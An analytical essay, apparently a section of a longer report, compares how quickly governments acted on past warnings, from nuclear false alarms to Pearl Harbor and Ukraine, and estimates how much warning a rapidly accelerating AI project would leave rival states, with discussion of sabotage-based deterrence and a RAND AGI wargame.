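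The snapback countdown also continued when circumstances changed. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025) shows that Russia and China used their draft resolution to welcome a new agreement between Iran and the inspectors and to ask for more time for diplomacy. Iran's supporters needed votes to get that time, whereas under ordinary rules the Europeans would have needed votes to act on their doubts about the agreement.

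### Minutes to decide on a launch

Thirty days also gives diplomats time to bargain. A president facing a missile attack would have about 30 minutes, the flight time of a land-based missile between Russia and the United States. One option in that time is launch under attack, which means firing missiles after the enemy has launched but before its warheads arrive. The National Security Archive (2019) traces how this option entered American war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan. The president still makes the decision, but the response can be fast because the options are prepared in advance and the crews are always ready.

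In 1975 researchers at RAND estimated that American missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision, so he would have to decide within about 23 minutes of the enemy launch. Before then, satellites have to detect the launch, officers have to rule out a false alarm, and somebody has to reach the president and explain his options. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cites estimates that he would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear dangers, estimates that he would have two or three minutes at best. Both figures depend on how long the earlier steps take, but either would leave him no time to consult an ally or ask for new evidence.

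A submarine near the coast could leave even less time. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report that a submarine off Oregon had launched a missile. It was a false alarm, but according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom said afterwards that it had made him wonder "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". That is less than the seven minutes the American missiles needed.

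Supporters of launch under attack argue that it deters an enemy who might otherwise hope to destroy the missiles in their silos. Critics reply that the time pressure could start a nuclear war by mistake. The critics' case is stronger for a country with missile submarines at sea, because it could wait, lose some of its missiles, and still retaliate.

### What stopped the false alarms

After the American missile warning system failed twice in one week, Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated it. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), they counted 147 occasions between January 1979 and June 1980 on which duty officers conferred about a possible threat to North America. Four of these led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior people. None reached the final level, which includes the president.

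| Date | Cause | What the forces did | What exposed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | Test data entered the live system | Ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off | Satellites and radars showed no missiles |
| 3 June 1980 | A faulty computer chip | Bomber crews started their engines, and a command plane took off in the Pacific | Sensors showed nothing, and command posts saw different numbers |
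| 6 June 1980 | The same chip | Bomber crews started their engines | Sensors showed nothing |
| 26 September 1983 | A Soviet satellite misread sunlight | An automatic alert went to the Soviet general staff | The officer on duty doubted so small an attack, and radar showed nothing |

During the NORAD false alarm of November 1979, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed inconsistencies within a minute. Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote in a memorandum for the president that they had concluded in less than six minutes that the attack was not real (forwarded to Brzezinski by Odom, 1979, in *NORAD False Alarm*). The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes.

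According to Robert Gates's memoir, Brzezinski was told at 3 a.m. that 2,200 missiles were on their way, and he was a minute from phoning Carter when a third call cancelled the alarm. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) links this story to the November alarm. But PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* says that alarm began shortly before 9 a.m., so either the date or the hour must be wrong.

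The timeline for 3 June 1980 is better documented. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, reconstructed it from declassified papers. SAC's screen showed two missiles at 2:25 a.m. and 200 missiles 18 seconds later. A faulty chip was inserting the digit 2 into messages that should have contained only zeros. At 2:27 SAC sent its crews to start their engines, and at 2:28 NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything. But new false numbers kept appearing, and at 2:49 an officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, which ended at 2:57. NORAD reached the right answer in three minutes, but the alarm lasted 32 minutes, longer than a missile's flight from Russia.

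Hart and Goldwater write that the officer called the conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this too generous and asks why nobody ended the alarm sooner. His question is fair, since the conference led to further precautions, including the launch of the Pacific command plane. Three days later SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again, although NORAD was then trying to reproduce the fault.

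The 1983 alarm came six weeks before Able Archer. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded a Soviet warning bunker, judged within five minutes that it was false (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001, *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*). According to Russia Matters, he had learned to expect a massive American attack, but his screens showed only five missiles. Petrov deserves credit for rejecting the computer's warning, but he probably did not prevent a war single-handed, because several levels of command stood above him and Soviet plans called for retaliation only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

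His reasoning about the number of missiles would not have worked in 1979, when the false data showed the kind of mass attack that officers expected. The sensors were a more reliable check because they did not depend on the computers that had failed. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine and radars detect the missile itself, so one fault is unlikely to cause false readings in both.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, and the records support that conclusion. But Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued that officers might have gone further if the Soviets had been testing missiles at the same time, or if relations had been worse. He also thought officials blamed a cheap chip to avoid admitting that they had designed parts of the system badly.

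### When speed is worth buying

A government that receives a warning can act at once or check the warning first. Let *q* be the probability that the warning is true, *D* the extra harm from delay if it is true, *F* the harm from acting if it is false, and *s* the share of false warnings that the check would catch. Assume that the check never rejects a true warning. Acting at once is then better when *qD* > (1 − *q*)*sF*, or equivalently when *q* > *sF*/(*D* + *sF*). This is the test from the Syrian case, except that *D* is now the harm from waiting instead of the harm that a strike would prevent.

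Suppose, with invented numbers, that one alarm in 1,000 is real and a check catches 90 per cent of the false ones. Starting the bombers' engines on a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, while losing the bombers on the ground does 10,000. Waiting for the check then adds 10 units of expected harm, while acting at once adds about 0.9 from false alarms the check would have caught, so the crews should start their engines. If the response is instead to launch missiles, and a mistaken launch would do a million units of harm while delay would still do 10,000, acting at once adds about 900,000 units of expected harm. The president should check first unless he is already about 99 per cent sure that the alarm is real.

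The alarm is equally likely to be real in both cases, but the answers differ because crews can switch off an engine and nobody can recall a missile. Hart and Goldwater were therefore right to call SAC's precautions prudent. But starting the engines carries some risk if the other side is watching. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter after the 1979 alarm that such errors were "fraught with a tremendous danger". In the example, checking first is the better choice if the precaution has even about a one in 100,000 chance of provoking a nuclear war.

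Pre-delegation and automatic defaults need a stricter test because their designers must choose a rule before they see the warning. They should judge the rule by the alarms that will trigger it rather than by the attack they have in mind. None of the 147 possible threats in 1979 and 1980 turned out to be an attack.

Making a check faster is often better than skipping it. Before June 1980, SAC's duty officer had orders to alert the crews at any sign of a missile attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, he had to compare NORAD's data with the signals coming directly from the sensors. The comparison adds little delay, so *D* is small, and it would have caught the errors of that June.

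For the sanctions on Iran, *D* was large because the Europeans would have lost the ability to use the snapback after 18 October. *F* was also larger than it seems, because lifting sanctions that had returned by mistake would have required a new Security Council resolution, which any permanent member could have vetoed.

### Adding AI to the warning system

AI could shorten the analysis stage by combining thousands of sensor readings into one assessment. Podvig doubts that leaving the final decision to a human would be enough protection. In June 1980, officers took a screen of random numbers seriously even though they could see that the satellites and radars had detected nothing. He asks what they would have done if a sophisticated AI system had produced the screen. A call to NORAD might not have resolved the question if nobody there understood how the system had reached its assessment.

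This argument is an analogy from one accident and does not test how officers behave with such a system. An AI aid might equally have flagged the nonsensical numbers at once. Much would depend on whether officers could still see the separate sensor data. If the system replaced that data with a single verdict, it would save time, but officers would have nothing independent to check the verdict against, which would lower *s*.

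Faster analysis would also have saved little time on 3 June, because NORAD reported within three minutes that its sensors had detected nothing, and procedure took up the other 29 minutes.

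## What the intervals show when set side by side

Procedure took far longer than analysis in the false alarm of June 1980. The delays in the other cases can also be divided into time spent on analysis and time spent on procedure, although some of them lasted for years.

The table uses the five clock readings from the invented border crisis example. A range means the value depends on which first sign or which response one counts. A question mark means a date is missing or disputed. The last column names the longest of the four stages before the decision, so it leaves out execution.

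| Case | First sign to recognition | Recognition to leader told | Leader told to decision | Decision to first effect | Longest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor, 1941 | 74 days | After the attack | After the attack | After the attack | Analysis |
| Soviet atomic test, 1949 | 16 days to 33 months | 1 day | 2 days (announcement) to 133 days (hydrogen bomb) | 1 day to 33 months | Choice? |
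| Syria's reactor, 2007 (Israel) | Up to 6 years? | Days | 6 months | Hours | Collection? |
| Cuba, 1962 | 24 to 187 days | Under 1 day | 4 days | 3 days | Collection |
| Israel, 1973 | 10 days to 11 months | Under 1 day? | 4 to 6 hours | Hours to days? | Analysis |
| Israel, 2023 | 17 months to 5 years | After the attack | After the attack | After the attack | Analysis |
| Able Archer, 1983 | 4 years 4 months? | Leader told 3 years 8 months earlier | No decision | None | Analysis |
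| Kuwait, 1990 | 15 days | Under 1 day? | 10 hours (assets) to 5 days (troops) | 1 to 2 days (troops) | Analysis |
| Ukraine, 2021–22 | Up to 6 months? | Days? | 4 weeks (envoy) to 20 weeks (main sanctions) | Days? | Choice |
| India's tests, 1998 (United States) | 6 hours to 3 months? | Under 1 day | 2 days | None visible | Analysis |
| Pakistan's reply, 1998 | Under 1 day | Under 1 day | 14 days | 3 days | Choice |
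| September 11 plot, 2001 | 17 months to 6 years | Up to 39 days? | No decision in 36 days | None | Analysis |
| United 93, 2001 | 4 minutes | 38 to 43 minutes | Seconds | Too late | Dissemination |

Analysis took longest in seven of the thirteen rows, which supports Grabo's view that weak analysis is the main cause of failed warnings. In the 1949 row, choice took longest if we count from the radioactive dust, but analysis did if we count from the calcium reports.

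Warnings usually reached the leader within about a day of recognition. This makes dissemination look easier than it was, because the table tracks only delivery to the leader. In 1941 the grid request never reached commanders in Hawaii, and in 2001 FBI field offices heard little of what the White House knew. In the Able Archer row, the warning reached the leader before recognition because William Casey sent Reagan his staff's view long before the agencies accepted it.

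The three recent counterparts do not show governments getting faster. Washington recognized the threat to Ukraine about twenty weeks before the invasion, compared with less than a day for Kuwait, but spent most of the extra time deciding what to do. Israel had a longer written warning in 2023 than in 1973 and made less use of it.

### How quickly leaders chose

Leaders in these cases seem to decide within days once the evidence is unmistakable, but it takes weeks, months or years to become so. "Unmistakable" is also hard to define. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) describes a planning session at which American officers spent more than 90 minutes trying to agree on what an unambiguous sign of war would be, and finished with stronger and more divergent views than they had started with. A workable standard is that evidence is unmistakable when most of the responsible analysts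 have stopped offering an innocent explanation for it.

By that standard, Meir decided on mobilisation within six hours, Clinton imposed sanctions on India in two days and Kennedy settled on a blockade in four. George H. W. Bush ordered troops to Saudi Arabia about five days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, once King Fahd had agreed to receive them. Western governments announced measures against Russia's central bank two days after Russia attacked Ukraine.

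Three leaders took much longer. Sharif took 14 days to decide on a test, Truman took 133 to order work on the hydrogen bomb, and Olmert took six months to bomb the reactor. None of them would have lost much by waiting. Sharif's engineers needed most of those two weeks anyway, nobody yet knew how to build a hydrogen bomb, and the Syrian reactor was not yet running. Kennedy, by contrast, had estimates of when each missile site would be ready to fire. Clear evidence may therefore lead to a quick decision only when the leader can also see a deadline. This is a guess from a handful of cases, but it explains the exceptions better than the size of the commitment does, since sending an army to Saudi Arabia was a large commitment and was still decided quickly.

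The quick decisions also came late. In the cases of Kuwait, India's nuclear tests and the response of Ukraine's European allies, leaders had no unmistakable evidence until the event itself, so they were choosing how to respond to something they could no longer prevent. Kennedy and Olmert had such evidence well before the danger had fully developed, and Meir had it about ten hours before the attack.

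Biden's case fits the pattern least well. His officials were convinced months before the invasion, yet the heaviest sanctions came after it. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* calls this the "Warning Paradox," in which institutions do not turn correct intelligence into preventive action in time. The label fits the late weapons deliveries better than the sanctions, which Washington held back on purpose.

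### A larger sample

Thirteen rows are too few to establish a pattern. The best place to look for more is the International Crisis Behavior project, which political scientists founded in 1975 to record crises between states. Version 16 of its data covers 512 crises from 1918 to 2021 and has 1,131 "crisis actor" entries, each for one state's experience of one crisis.

The codebook *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918–2001* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld, 2003) includes a measure of the days between a leader's perception of the trigger and the state's major response. Coders use diaries, memoirs and speeches to date the perception. They date the response to when leaders formulated it, or to when leaders carried it out if that is the only date available. The day of the trigger counts as day 1, so a same-day decision scores 1, and Kennedy's four days from hearing about the missiles to choosing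 the quarantine would score 5.

This closely matches the interval from "leader told" to "decision". It excludes the time before the leader perceived a threat, when most of the long delays in the table occurred. Researchers can therefore use the dataset to test whether leaders choose quickly, but not whether governments are slow to notice threats.

Even that test is biased towards speed. Under the project's definition, a state is in crisis only if its top leaders see a threat to basic values, a limited time to respond and a high probability of fighting. Leaders who think time is short will tend to hurry. Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb would probably not qualify, because nobody expected it to lead to fighting in the near future. The project's published data on near crises, in which leaders see a threat and a time limit but no raised likelihood of fighting, would make a useful comparison.

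A better test would compare how fast leaders respond to different kinds of trigger. In their codebook, Brecher and Wilkenfeld classify an invasion as a violent act and an intelligence report as an "external change". Their example of the latter is the intelligence that the Soviet Union was building a submarine base at Cienfuegos, Cuba, which set off a crisis for the United States on 16 September 1970. If leaders respond faster to violent acts than to intelligence reports, that would support the idea that unmistakable evidence speeds up decisions. The result would need careful interpretation, because the "external change" category also includes new weapons and shifts in the regional balance of power. The codebook contains only definitions, so it does not settle the question.

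Researchers on the project have studied what states do in a crisis more than how long they take to do it. In *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis*, Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024) analysed 300 crises between 1963 and 2019 as a sequence of trigger, response and counter-response, and asked when each step turned violent. None of the 20 chapter titles in *A Century of International Crisis Behavior* (University of Michigan Press, 2026), the project's latest survey of its field, mentions response time.

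A fast decision is not always a good one, as Kennedy's early leaning towards an air strike suggests. In their work on escalation, Beardsley and colleagues point out that a state that turns quickly to violence may make its threats more believable but its promises less so, because the other side doubts that it would keep a settlement. They also found that states were best placed to avoid unwanted escalation when their own moves were non-violent.

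### What the sample leaves out

Most of these cases are well known because something went wrong. Disasters also lead to inquiries, whose records supply the hours and minutes in the table. If a warning prevents an attack, there may be nothing to investigate.

The histories of these failures also include some apparent successes. Brecher and Wilkenfeld date Kuwait's request for British help against an expected Iraqi attack to 30 June 1961. British troops went in quickly, and Iraq did not invade. In 1995, American diplomats helped delay India's nuclear tests. Including these two cases in the table would probably have made governments look faster. But it is hard to prove that a warning prevented something. Iraq, for example, may never have intended to attack in 1961.

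The choice of first sign distorts the table more. It takes hindsight to pick out the message that mattered. Moving the first sign for Cuba from the refugee's description of a missile to the April intercept makes the delay almost eight times as long. For the Hamas attack, the interval is about five years if counted from the first version of the plan, but about a day and a half if counted from the first activated SIM cards.

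The table also leaves out warnings that leaders were right to ignore. Suppose a government receives 100 equally alarming reports over ten years, of which five are true, and waits for more evidence each time. It will be right to wait 95 times, but historians will write about the other five. Similarly, there is no famous book about the analysts who correctly set aside the CIA's 211 early reports of missiles in Cuba. A reader of these histories could conclude that waiting is always a mistake.

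These biases probably exaggerate the time before recognition, and they certainly make that delay look easier to avoid. The interval from "leader told" to "decision" is less distorted by hindsight, because it starts with a recorded briefing or telephone call. But famous crises tend to have deadlines, so this interval may understate how long leaders usually take to decide. Averaging either column across cases would mean little. Comparing the stages within one case is safer, as long as the comparison does not depend on a doubtful first sign.

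### Disbelief, postponement and existing policy

Stares notes in *Foreign Policy Crises* that people who study these events usually distinguish failures of intelligence from failures of policy response. The main rival explanations of delay concern the policy response.

Betts argues in *Surprise Attack* that surprise attacks happen because political leaders do not believe warnings, not because intelligence services fail to give them. The Chinese intervention in Korea in 1950 fits this view well. Kuwait fits it partly, since Bush trusted Arab leaders over his own agencies, though most of his analysts also doubted that Iraq would launch a full invasion. The 1973 war fits less well, because Meir's intelligence chief had told her that war was unlikely, and she acted within hours of hearing otherwise. In 1962 the head of the CIA suspected the truth while his analysts rejected it. Disbelief was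 common in these cases, but more often among analysts than among leaders. Betts's view is easier to defend if analysts pick up their assumptions from the people they serve, and after India's tests Admiral Jeremiah found that the two groups shared a mindset.

Alexander George and Jane Holl argued in a 1997 paper for the Carnegie Commission on Preventing Deadly Conflict that accepting a warning forces a leader to make a hard choice, which gives the leader a motive to put off accepting it. Truman's referral of the hydrogen bomb to a committee looks like postponement, as do the 222 days that Richard Clarke waited for a cabinet-level meeting on al-Qaeda. The 1962 ban on publishing unapproved reports of offensive weapons had a similar motive. But not every wait was an evasion, since Olmert used the summer of 2007 to seek American help and plan the raid.

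A third explanation is that the warning contradicts what the government is already doing. Copple attributes this explanation to Douglas Borer, Stephen Twining and Randy Burkett, who believe that American intelligence gave unambiguous warning of the Korean War, the Tet Offensive in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. They say presidents and defence officials largely failed to recognize these warnings because they were pursuing other policies. Able Archer is the best example in the table, because accepting that Moscow was afraid would have strengthened the case for delaying the new missiles in Europe. The explanation fits September 11 less well, since no American policy depended on al-Qaeda being harmless.

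One way to tell these explanations apart is to look at what ended the delay. If leaders did not believe the warning, better evidence should have persuaded them to act, as the U-2 photographs did in Washington in 1962. If they understood the choice but were postponing it, they should have acted only under a deadline or public pressure. Truman, for example, gave public excitement as his reason for going ahead. Germany's change of mind about arming Ukraine is harder to classify, because the invasion both proved the warning right and wrecked the policy the warning had contradicted. Either could have caused the change.

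Copple's explanation is that military planners design responses that depend on unambiguous warning, then wait for a certainty that may not come. She wants them to plan around an adversary's posture and readiness for war instead. Israel's experience in 1973 supports her view. By her account, the army assumed it would have 48 hours of unambiguous warning to call up its reserves. Bar-Joseph's account gives four to six days, but even 48 hours was far more than the army got. However, her approach would mean more false alarms, and the expensive alert in spring 1973 had helped discredit the next warning.

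Some delays had nothing to do with belief or policy, such as those caused by the Navy's missing translator in 1941 and the cloud over Cuba in 1962.

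## How much warning a fast AI project would leave

Suppose a state or company attempts a capability dash, a concentrated effort to reach a decisive AI capability before rivals can respond. The time available to a rival government runs from the first detectable sign of the dash to the point where a response no longer helps. The government's margin is that time minus the delay between the first sign and the first effect of its response.

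The margin depends on what the response is for. In 1990 Iraq invaded Kuwait 16 days after the first sign, and the first American troops reached Saudi Arabia about a week after the invasion. The margin for saving Kuwait was therefore about minus one week, but the margin for protecting Saudi Arabia was positive, because Iraq had not attacked it by the time the troops landed.

The earlier cases give a range of delays in government action, but the only guides to how long a fast AI project would take are models of how fast AI could improve.

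### Ten times faster in a year and a half

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that progress could become ten times faster within about 1.5 years of AI research being fully automated, if the returns to research stay high and no other bottleneck emerges. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The paper's co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers from the leading AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic.

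The result depends on two opposing forces. Better AI adds research labour, but new ideas become harder to find. If *A* is the quality of AI software and *E* is the amount of research labour, the model is

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here λ measures how much research speeds up with extra labour, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, so the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if λ/β, called the returns to research effort, is above 1.

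Chan and colleagues set λ to 1.40 and β to 1.01, the average values from a 2025 analysis by Ho and Whitfill. With these values, each doubling of *A* makes progress about 1.31 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as they assume, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress is by then more than ten times as fast as at the start.

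The inputs are uncertain. Ho and Whitfill studied three fields of AI research, and in two of them the 90 per cent range for the returns to research effort extends well below 1, where progress would slow down. Their data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains they attribute to software may have come from hardware. Other errors, such as leaving out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, could make the estimate too low. The 1.5 years is best treated as a plausible fast case. That period starts at full automation, which had not happened by August 2026, when AI completed 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent in March.

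### Converting the forty days

In 1962, forty days passed between the first sighting of a missile convoy in Havana and Kennedy's speech. At ten times today's pace, AI would make about 400 days' worth of progress in that time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) instead compresses the Cuban crisis tenfold, to 31 hours. That is not much more than 24 hours, a limit that Robert Kennedy thought would have led to a riskier choice. The paper also describes a version of the century from 1925 to 2025 with the same technological change, but with people awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

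Slower acceleration is easier to observe. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. It estimated that the company was progressing on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

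The table converts four past intervals into days of progress at the original pace.

| Interval | Actual days | At 1.4 times the pace | At 2 times | At 3 times | At 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy chooses a blockade | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 40 |
| Soviet test to Truman's announcement | 25 | 35 | 50 | 75 | 250 |
| Havana sighting to Kennedy's speech | 40 | 56 | 80 | 120 | 400 |
| Biden hears of Russia's plan to the main sanctions | 140 | 196 | 280 | 420 | 1,400 |

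Over the forty days, a rival still working at the original pace would fall another 360 days behind a project moving ten times as fast, but only another 40 days behind one moving twice as fast.

These figures show how much would change while a government deliberated. Whether its response would come too late also depends on when it notices. If we draw Chan and colleagues' model as a smooth curve, progress is twice as fast after about 9.5 months, five times as fast after 15 and ten times as fast after 17. We can assume, somewhat arbitrarily, that a response no longer helps once progress is ten times as fast.

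| The clock starts when | Days left | Margin with a 40-day delay | Margin with a 140-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does all AI research | 520 | 480 | 380 |
| Progress is twice as fast | 230 | 190 | 90 |
| Progress is five times as fast | 60 | 20 | −80 |

A government that noticed at the start could take as long as Biden and his allies did and still have a year left. One that noticed at the fivefold stage would have to act about as quickly as Kennedy did. But some earlier delays were much longer. Before September 11, nobody understood the CIA's cable about a future hijacker for 17 months, and a delay that long would last the whole window.

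### Reasons to expect slower progress

Chan and colleagues' calculation leaves out limits on computing power. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. It is unclear whether experiments have to grow that much, since researchers can already predict some results from very small ones.

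Training the largest models can take three months or more. If each improvement needed its own run, and the runs had to happen one after another, a company could make only about four improvements a year, however capable its AI researchers were. Companies can partly avoid this by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training. Data may also run short, because the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. AI can generate its own practice material in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, but this is harder in fields such as biology that depend on slow experiments.

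Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its Anthropic study, has estimated how much these limits already matter. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she roughly calculates that doubling the overall pace of progress requires speeding up researchers' work about tenfold. Software is only one source of progress, so software research has to go two to three times as fast. That research also depends on computing power for experiments, so researchers' work has to speed up by roughly the square of that, or four to nine times. The rest of the tenfold figure makes up for ideas getting harder to find. Cotra still expects the acceleration to compound, and says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work) within a year. But by the same arithmetic, even a very large speed-up in researchers' work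 produces a much smaller speed-up in progress, unless computing power grows faster too.

There is also direct evidence of slower progress. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and said that people were still involved even as AI took over parts of the work. METR's note *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked at public records of improvements to algorithms. METR was puzzled to find no clear change in the rate of progress, even in two series where AI had contributed, although the discovery of software vulnerabilities and mathematical results had sped up.

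Google's position was less clear by the end of November. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads its AI laboratory, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements may be compatible if AI speeds up some steps while people still limit the whole process, or the situation may have changed between them. Present evidence makes a twofold acceleration at one company plausible, but a tenfold acceleration is still a projection.

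### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think states could discourage a dash for superintelligence by threatening to sabotage it. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could threaten its rivals' survival, so the rivals would try to disable the project first. The options range from cyberattacks that spoil a training run to missile strikes on data centres. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A nuclear power can deter an attack by promising to retaliate afterwards, but a saboteur has to act before the rival succeeds, so the threat is credible only if the saboteur is likely to notice the project in time.

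Jason Ross Arnold doubts that a fast AI project would leave much warning. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he argues that progress may come in bursts, too fast for spies to understand and leaders to act on. States can count a rival's chips and data centres, but a better algorithm is much harder to detect. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had cost considerably less to develop than its American competitors. Arnold also worries about false alarms. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service and mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence. If each side fears noticing too late, each has a reason to strike early and knows that the other does too.

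In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that these dangers come from the race for superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks fully automated research could reach superintelligence in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, which would leave "plenty of time to disrupt". If that proved wrong, states could use inspections to enforce earlier limits with wider safety margins.

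Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, also expects there to be time. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, he considers an American attempt to gain a decisive lead in AI, which China might want to stop. China might miss the attempt if AI improved too quickly, and the United States might never gain that lead if AI improved too slowly. If the progress took months to years, China would probably have time to notice and respond.

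Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that sabotage itself could be fast. A cyberattack prepared in advance might take hours, as Israel's raid on the Syrian reactor did. But "months to years" is the length of the whole window, and the margin is what remains after the delay. China might recognise the danger late because, according to Delaney, influential people there seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, their doubt could mislead Chinese analysts as the "conception" misled Israel's in 1973.

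Even if China noticed the project in time, it might not stop it. Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 per cent chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show how a result can be unlikely even when each step towards it is likely. China's leaders would also have to decide how much proof justifies a strike, as Bush and Olmert did over Syria.

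### Where the comparison with past crises breaks down

The Soviet bomb test of 1949 happened on a particular day and left fallout that laboratories could analyse. AI progress is continuous, so a fast AI project might never produce a comparable event. Delaney points out that a country could expand its data centres and training runs in small steps, none of them large enough to provoke an attack.

Even a numerical threshold may not settle when a dash has begun. Anthropic's safety policy sets one at roughly twice the fastest pace of progress before AI contributed much to the research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in August the company told the public that AI was not yet speeding up its research "by a factor of 2". In a private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two but said the true figure might be higher, and METR calculated 1.97 from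 one of the company's indicators. By November Anthropic said it might soon meet the threshold, while Cotra thought it already had. They disagreed about whether the pace had doubled even though they had far better information than a foreign intelligence service would.

Most of the evidence is also private. Companies use their newest systems internally first, so much of their research could become automated before outsiders know. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A government might therefore have trouble noticing a fast AI project at a company in its own country, let alone one abroad.

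Experts disagree about what the available evidence shows. At a July 2025 workshop described in CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, some saw the growing use of AI in research as a step towards full automation, while others saw an ordinary extension of existing software tools. More testing may not resolve the disagreement, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

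In some ways a fast AI project would be easier to detect than many past threats. Training a leading model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are hard to hide. Companies say openly that they want to automate their research, whereas Sadat and Hamas hid their plans. Governments therefore already have strategic warning, but they may never get tactical warning because there might be no equivalent of a fleet sailing or a missile convoy.

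Kennedy took four days to choose a response to the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but he started with photographs that his analysts no longer disputed. If a fast AI project produced no evidence of that kind, the months or years that past governments spent before recognising a threat would be a better guide to how long governments would take to act than the days they took to choose a response.

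## How governments have acted on warnings about AI

No government has yet had to respond to a rival's capability dash. Officials have rehearsed for one, and since January 2025 they have had to deal with several smaller AI surprises. Most of the warnings about these surprises came from AI companies or their employees, not from spying on a rival.

### RAND's Two Moonshots exercise

RAND ran an exercise called Two Moonshots six times and published the results in October 2025 (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Participants played senior officials who had to recommend a course of action to the president. They first received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. AGI usually means AI that can do almost any task at least as well as a person. In the second round,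 a leading American company said it had reached what it considered AGI and asked the government for direct support.

The participants mainly wanted to know whether the technical claims behind China's timetable and the company's announcement were true. Officials could not easily check these claims. The participants also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether reaching AGI first would give a country a lasting advantage. Many recommended more investment and looser energy rules to speed up American companies, and some proposed giving them access to sensitive or even classified data.

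The participants disagreed most about whether the greater danger was AI's threat to humanity or falling behind China. Those more worried about falling behind wanted to hinder Chinese progress or accelerate American progress, while those more worried about AI itself were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing. Participants who expected the first country's advantage to last longer considered measures that could destabilise relations with China more seriously.

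Participants also disagreed about how much time the government had to act, partly because they defined AGI differently. Those who expected the winner of the AGI race to gain a decisive advantage wanted an aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its normal procedures. The choice of definition could therefore affect whether a president bypasses those procedures.

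The exercise is better evidence about how governments choose a response than about the earlier stages. Each session lasts two hours, according to Girven, a member of RAND's team. Participants received the intelligence at the start, so they skipped the stages in which most of the long delays in past crises occurred. They still spent much of their time asking whether the claims were true, which suggests a real president would send some questions back to the analysts.

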